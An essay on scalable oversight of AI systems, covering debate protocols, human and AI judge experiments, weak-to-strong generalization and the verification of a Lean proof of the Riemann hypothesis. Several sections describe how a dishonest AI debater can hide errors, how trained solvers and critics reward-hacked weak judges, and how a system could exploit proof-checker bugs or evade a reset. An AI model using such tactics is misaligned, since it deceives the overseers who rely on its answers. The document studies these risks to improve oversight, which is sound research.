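Scalable oversight relies on cases where checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. For example, an opponent can demonstrate a weakness in the Go program KataGo by capturing its ring of stones. A beginner who knows the rules can see the capture, even if they could never have found the attack. In such cases, an overseer can accept answers it could not have produced, so conservative limits no longer have to block them.

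### When checking is easier than finding

Computer scientists describe the difference between finding an answer and checking one with two classes of problem. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a clash-free timetable for a thousand exams may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished timetable by comparing the exams two at a time.

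*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extended this idea to human overseers. People can do some tasks themselves. They can't do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can judge the result. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw that people would miss unless someone pointed it out, and the objection may be flawed too.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. Inspecting a single item can't confirm that an option is the best one or that a long document contains no mistakes. Someone who asks where to go on holiday and hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether a better destination exists. Checking can even take longer than finding the answer, as it did with Claude's attack on AES.

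### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed a game for such cases. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In the holiday example, one system answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every consideration, on the assumption that each side has chosen its best reply.

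The same game can shrink a very large claim. Suppose a system reads 1,048,576 hospital records and reports that 5,001 of them describe a certain rash, when the true number is 5,000. A second system acts as its opponent. The first system has to give a count for each half of the archive, and the two counts must add up to 5,001, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent names a wrong half, the first system splits that half in two, and they continue:

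| Halvings | Records in dispute | First system's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 5,001 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 2,512 | 2,511 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge does 20 additions and reads one record. If the first system had counted correctly, the opponent would have lost, because any half the opponent named would have led to a record the first system had read correctly.

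This works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong and points it out. The verdict also depends on the judge reading one record correctly. A dishonest system can choose where to put its extra case, so it will pick the record the judge is most likely to misread.

Irving and colleagues hoped that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but called whether this is true an empirical question.

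### What complexity theory promises

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized debate whose judge runs in polynomial time. The first debater can win if it has an opening statement that lets it answer whatever its opponent says, turn after turn, so that the judge accepts in the end. With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as problems such as perfect play in a Go game with a limited number of moves. Without a debate, the same judge can check only answers to NP problems.

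The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

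The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy rather than a prediction. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

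In their simplest illustration, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does by using a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

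Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge would probably notice this trick. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. The argument soon depends on false subclaims that neither side can identify.

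Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would look the same to this judge, so the judge has to accept both or reject both. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors would not change the conclusion. They thought many important decisions lack such an argument.

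### Newer protocols and their assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that in some debates the honest side can win with a polynomial-time strategy. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the AI system's own computation is short.

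*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding a flaw to the debater making the claim. This debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins and the judge rejects the claim. An obfuscated argument therefore fails, because the prover can't identify which probabilities are wrong.

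An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation, but an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. The conclusion then has a 37% chance of being right, and the prover would struggle to show that 99.9% is unreasonable for any one step. The protocol prevents false acceptances by allowing false rejections. It handles long chains of reasoning poorly, and formal proof checking by computer may do better on them. The last three authors listed on the July 2026 version found and fixed an error in the definition of stability used in the first version of the main theorem.

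All these protocols need an honest debater on one side. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) tried to do without one in *How to Avoid Debate*. This is impossible in general, because if a result depends on every one of a million human judgments, the verifier has to check them all. Their main protocols therefore require the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments change. The count of 5,001 rashes isn't robust. But suppose the system claims only that more than 4,000 records describe the rash, when the true number is 3,000. It must have misread at least 1,001 records, and an overseer who checks 3,200 records chosen at random will catch an error about 95% of the time.

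For this to work, the system has to commit to its readings before it learns which ones the overseer will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by resetting the system. The verifier saves the system's state, asks one question, restores the state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In the paper's test, the verifier made about 76 queries to the source of judgments, while the largest computation used 67 million judgments. That source was a simple digit-recognition program, not a person. The guarantee also fails if the system can store information somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

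| Protocol | Needs an honest debater? | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Yes | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Yes | Debaters can write out the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Yes | A correct claim has a stable argument |
| Single-prover proofs (2026) | No | The result is robust, or the data source has a special algebraic structure |
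| Rewindable proofs (2026) | No | The result is robust, and the verifier can fully reset the system |

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, chose which pixels to reveal. With four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

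Later researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently work better than having judges answer the questions on their own. Some of the early success probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

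Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld no information from the judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The last column shows how many points debate added to the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

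| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

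The first gain halved to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The two small differences could have been due to chance. In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

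Human judges also became more accurate after debates. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and gave them pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to chance. A second group, which read debates before discussing them, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect is probably real, but a judge who is right 58% or even 63% of the time is a poor basis for releasing an answer. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence.

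The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), another study of human judges, found that the style of an argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right.

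### Training debaters to win

A model trained to win debates may find weaknesses in the judge that an untrained model would miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarded by a weaker model acting as judge. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was trained alongside the solver.

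The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for true answers. The gain from debate is small, but accuracy with debate also held up as training continued. That matters when nobody knows the answers, because a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

The method needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Such a critic would cause correct answers to be rejected, presumably more easily when they look strange. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, but 150 words may not be enough to explain a real flaw in an unfamiliar proof.

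### A person as the verifier

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for human mistakes, whereas most theories of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. They adapt the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier by answering its questions. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. The person picks a detail to check, the model supplies it, and each check the model passes adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first.

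Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, but it actually breaks 10 of them. If each check picks a requirement at random, with repeats allowed, it has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, so the schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, it takes 299 checks to bring its chance of passing below 5%. But if the organizer also sees a conflict where there is none in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only 75% of the time, and all 299 only 5% of the time.

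Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model answers, if two rates are known. These are how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person checking makes a mistake. The first rate depends on the structure of the task. For a schedule, it follows from choosing at random which requirements to check, but nobody knows it for a claim such as "this economic policy will work". Questions that only ask the model to explain itself don't count as evidence, however helpful the explanations are. The guarantees haven't been tested on people. The study's simulations used a second language model as the verifier.

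### When the advantage is knowledge

The theory of debate mostly assumes that AI systems are ahead of people in computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that the systems are more likely to be ahead because they have learned facts that people haven't. They doubt that any physical computer can efficiently solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

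This matters because debate checks reasoning. A system that has studied ten million scans may be right that a faint shadow is a tumour, yet have no chain of steps leading to that conclusion from facts the judge accepts. The opponent then has no argument to split in half. Barnes and Christiano had raised the same concern, noting that an expert may be justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

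People can sometimes check an answer without the knowledge used to find it. Claude presumably needed some knowledge of old software to guess that the elliptic-curve seeds came from drand48, but a short calculation then confirmed the guess. Debate has trouble only when learned knowledge has no consequences that the judge can check.

Lechner and colleagues also study how debaters learn what the judge will accept, which earlier theory assumed they already knew. In some problems, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. For any d above 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees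 the true labels apart from k corrupted ones, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes over a long run. These are worst-case results about abstract problems, so they don't predict how often a real debate would fail.

### Trusting a model beyond its labels

Weak-to-strong generalization does not require an argument. A weak overseer labels examples as well as it can, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Developers hope the stronger model will learn what the overseer meant rather than copy its mistakes. It might do so because it already has a good concept of the subject, so the labels only have to point to it.

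Suppose a teacher labels proofs as valid or invalid and gets 20% wrong at random. For a student that can already recognize valid proofs, validity is much simpler to learn than the teacher's scattered errors, so the student may end up far more accurate than the teacher. But if the teacher accepts every proof that cites a famous theorem, even the invalid ones, the student may learn that error because it is also a simple pattern.

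According to the evidence summarized in *Trust Functions* (2026), students can surpass their weak teachers but still do worse than models trained on true labels, and wrong labels do the most damage when new cases differ from the training data. Theorists have also linked the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher, which makes sense because a student that agreed on everything could not be more accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several proofs from 2025 that such gains are possible, including one for random feature networks, which are much simpler than the models in use today.

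The student is useful to an overseer because some of its answers differ from its teacher's, but those answers are also the hardest to trust. Any agreement filter based on the teacher would class them as out-of-envelope claims. Debate would at least give the overseer a reason to believe a particular answer, while under weak-to-strong generalization the overseer can rely only on the student's general reliability.

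### Does agreement between models help?

A second model could provide some evidence about such a claim. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small language model read another's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. The signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

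This signal helps catch ordinary mistakes, but it measures surprise, so like a novelty filter it would also flag a correct discovery. Models trained on similar texts may also share wrong beliefs.

Extra models, like extra checks, add little if they make the same mistakes. If K judges each have an error rate ε and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the share who are wrong is

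ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

Using three judges instead of one cuts the variance by two-thirds if the judges are uncorrelated, but by only 7% if their correlation is 0.9. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the formula behind these figures and reports that the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence of accuracy when a model has been trained to obtain it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a model can learn to satisfy several AI judges at once without becoming more accurate.

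### From checkable tasks to other tasks

Researchers can score an oversight method only on questions whose answers they know. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers, and Elasky and colleagues had test cases. Decisive evidence tends to exist for tasks like these. A program's critic can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input, whereas the critic of a plan for the next two centuries can only describe what might go wrong, and the planner can reply that it won't. Success with programs shows that a judge can use good evidence, but the plan's critic may have none to offer. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat success in areas such as experimental design as an untested hypothesis.

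Poor results are more informative, because a judge that stops checking when a critic appears, as the gpt-oss judge did, is unlikely to do better on questions where checking is harder. Researchers can also widen the gap in skill between judge and debater and measure how fast performance falls. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that did this in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

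### Which answers each method can reach

| Why people can't yet verify the answer | Debate or interactive proof | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is too long to read, but people can judge each step | Works if an honest opponent can find the errors, or if a false conclusion would need many of them | May give the right answer, but no evidence for this particular case |
| The judge lacks expertise | Helps modestly in experiments so far | May work if the teacher's errors are not systematic |
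| Only an experiment or time can settle it | Can test the reasoning, but not supply the result | Can predict the result and build up a track record |
| The system can't put its knowledge into steps | Works only if the knowledge has consequences that people can check | The main option, but riskier on unfamiliar cases |
| Nobody knows a way to check | Can expose contradictions, but not show that the answer is right | Gives an answer whose accuracy nobody can measure |

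Debate is most useful where labour or expertise is scarce. It can save an overseer from reading a million records or learning a new field, although the experiments with human judges suggest that someone should still check an important answer in another way. More argument can't supply a missing fact about the world. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

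## What is gained from a proof that computers accept and nobody has read?

In debate, a judge has to recognize a good argument. In mathematics, a computer program can be the judge, so nobody has to read the argument. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and has no explanatory paper. By the next day, both the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library and Lean's wider community had certified it as correct.

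In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x ln x. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

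The release contained 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it.

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, so an experienced mathematician would normally have ignored this one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second claimed proof on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The shorter proof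 was much easier to read but harder to verify.

### How a proof checker works

In Lean, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language that leaves no gaps. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an even number is even. "Even" means twice a whole number, so the proof starts with n = 2k and has to show that n² is also twice a whole number. The author supplies 2k², because n² = 2(2k²). Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem, regardless of how the author thought of 2k².

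Lean also comes with tools that search for proofs, and an AI model can write proofs too. None of these need to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A finished Lean proof is therefore a certificate that anyone who trusts the kernel can accept without trusting the author.

An author can still cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, or by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Anyone checking a proof therefore has Lean list the axioms that the final theorem depends on. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

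### Four questions about a checked proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. They appeared in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses them as its four grounds for certifying the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

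| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof | What the answer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match what mathematicians mean? | It is the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted | Human judgement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Computers |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found that it does | Computers, given a trusted copy of the statement |
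| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it | Computers, if the checkers don't share a bug |

The third question is necessary because an author could redefine the zeta function as something simpler somewhere in the 17 million lines. The final theorem would then look right but mean something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib, and the two tools compared the proved theorem with that statement.

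Running all the tests took computers days. On the morning of 22 November, Maier notes, some runs of Lean's own kernel on the full exported proof had not produced a result, and Buzzard was still waiting for one of the comparison runs. But by then Rubinstein had checked every file with Lean's kernel, a second, independently written kernel had checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, and neither check had found an error.

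### Judging the statement instead of the proof

Buzzard's first question is the only one that computers can't settle. He illustrates it with a version of Fermat's last theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean would never accept a proof of the resulting statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too weak. If the author had tried to exclude zero but accidentally written a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

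Someone who knows Lean can spot either error in a two-line statement, and Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about as short. Other statements are much longer once their definitions are included. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond what Mathlib provides.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The list includes 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, and Mathlib does not yet define most of them. Buzzard found that the file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

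Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some errors. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if one entry were defined so loosely that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and a proof would not reveal the problem. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines, which is a lot of work but far less than reading the proof.

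A Lean proof also doesn't certify a paper published alongside it. Torres gives the example of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In an October 2026 paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who learns the method from the written proof could be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

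### Bugs in the checker

A capable enough system could also get an invalid proof of a hard problem accepted by exploiting a bug in the proof checker's kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and discoveries in Lean and other proof checkers spiked briefly. Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked, but a system rewarded for accepted proofs would have an incentive to.

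The usual protection is to run several kernels written by different people. Breitner wanted a kernel with its own guarantee. His first attempt justified each step in a simpler logic while it ran, which was too slow for practical use. The next, con-leche, has a single proof that covers the whole checking method. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction like 0 = 1 has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory itself is inconsistent.

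The guarantee has some gaps. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so bugs in that kernel could in principle matter, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may be faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same method. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. Another concern is that Claude wrote both con-leche and most of the Riemann proof. However, nanoda and lean4lean, two checkers that other people had started before con-leche existed, also accepted the Riemann proof.

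These independent checks make such an improbable claim believable. Nobody knows how often a wrong proof would pass them all, but it is hard to see how one could get through several kernels built on different code.

The computing power needed to check such proofs is a more immediate problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since compiling AI-generated code means running it, and it could in theory delete his files. The Lean community is now discussing libraries of over a billion lines, and de Moura says the current way of running outside kernels won't scale to that size.

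### How often are unchecked proofs wrong?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and only some of the proofs had Lean code. Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In his Xena post, Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says that none of the three had Lean code.

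About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. Three withdrawals out of 400 is under 1%, but this is a minimum, because most of the papers have probably had few careful readers. The papers are also a selected group. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of those.

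A paper can have Lean code without its main result having been checked. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, though as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

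An earlier study gives a proper error rate, though for an older system. In early 2026 Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on 700 problems listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI check discarded most of the answers, and experts graded 200 of the rest. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a version of the problem that Erdős evidently hadn't intended, and only 13 correctly solved the intended one.

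*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new and that the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with only four new solutions. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs but could have accepted the 50 that answered the wrong question, because a formal proof of a misread problem is still a valid proof.

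The error rate has fallen since. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cites a test in which four AI systems available in late May answered ten unpublished research problems and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Each system therefore failed on at least three of the ten, which is still too many for a reader to accept a proof unchecked.

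### Is an answer a solution?

Many mathematicians accept that the Riemann proof is correct but are still unhappy with it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains why by distinguishing logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding much of it. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

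They wrote this about Navier–Stokes, before the Riemann proof, and concluded that OpenAI had produced an answer rather than a solution. They accept that the Lean proof makes the answer certain. They think the opposite failing, a brilliant idea with an incomplete proof, is just as serious because it can block a field for years while others wonder whether they can rely on it. They want both the idea and a complete proof before calling a problem solved.

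De Toffoli and Duede add, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that proofs are special because, in principle, anyone can go through one alone and see that it holds, without taking anybody's word for it. A person who accepts the Riemann proof is relying on software instead. This is a fair point, but relying on software is less of a change than it sounds, because few mathematicians have read the whole proof of every theorem they use, and dozens of people reran the Lean check on their own machines.

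Tao describes five stages a result should go through: someone finds a proof, verifies it, explains it clearly, gets the community to digest and accept it, and works it into the field's standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting.

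Tao thinks polished writing won't be enough. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Even a smooth one can be hard to learn from, because it may lack a cue that human authors tend to give. They slow down where they struggled, which shows readers where to pay attention.

In August, Tao proposed a rule of thumb that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's proof in November plainly didn't qualify. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), which criticizes OpenAI's October release, similarly argues that whoever proves a theorem should at least tell readers which steps needed new ideas and which were already known.

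Others put more weight on knowing that a result is true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of a computer-checked proof without an explanation depends on how much the result was doubted. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's last theorem, so they think Anthropic's 13-million-line proof probably has little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing his own Lean version of a more modern proof. For Navier–Stokes, the Lean proof was crucial because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Even there, they call a proof without an explanation a mixed blessing, because it can discourage people from trying to understand the result.

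By that standard the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis is worth a great deal. All the published results that assumed the hypothesis lost their "if" at once, and nobody had to understand the proof to remove it. One example is Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040 the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ × n × ln ln n,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. As Maier reports, volunteers joined an existing Lean proof of that link to Alpöge's theorem, and Robin's inequality was proved within two days.

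De Toffoli and Duede are right that the November release gave people almost no new ideas to work with, but "empty" is too strong a word for a result that settles so many others. Mathematicians want a proof to establish that a result is true and to give them ideas, and the certificate did only the first. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how hard it is to extract the ideas afterwards.

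### Explaining the Riemann proof

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had digested them, and put this one last. Progress since then has been quick:

| Date | Step | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge releases about 17 million lines of Lean | Any explanation for human readers |
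| 22 November | Rubinstein posts a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems | Thirteen hypotheses that the guide uses without proving |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posts a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines | A proof in ordinary mathematical prose |
| 2 December | Holtz posts a short derivation | The main arithmetic bound |

The shorter Lean proof has less than a 200th as many lines as the original and proves exactly the same theorems. Rubinstein confirmed on 26 November that it had passed every check, including the comparison of statements and the checks by six kernels. The original's length is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the mathematics has to be. Sernau's team also wrote a more readable edition, but at 300,000 lines it is still far too long to read like a paper.

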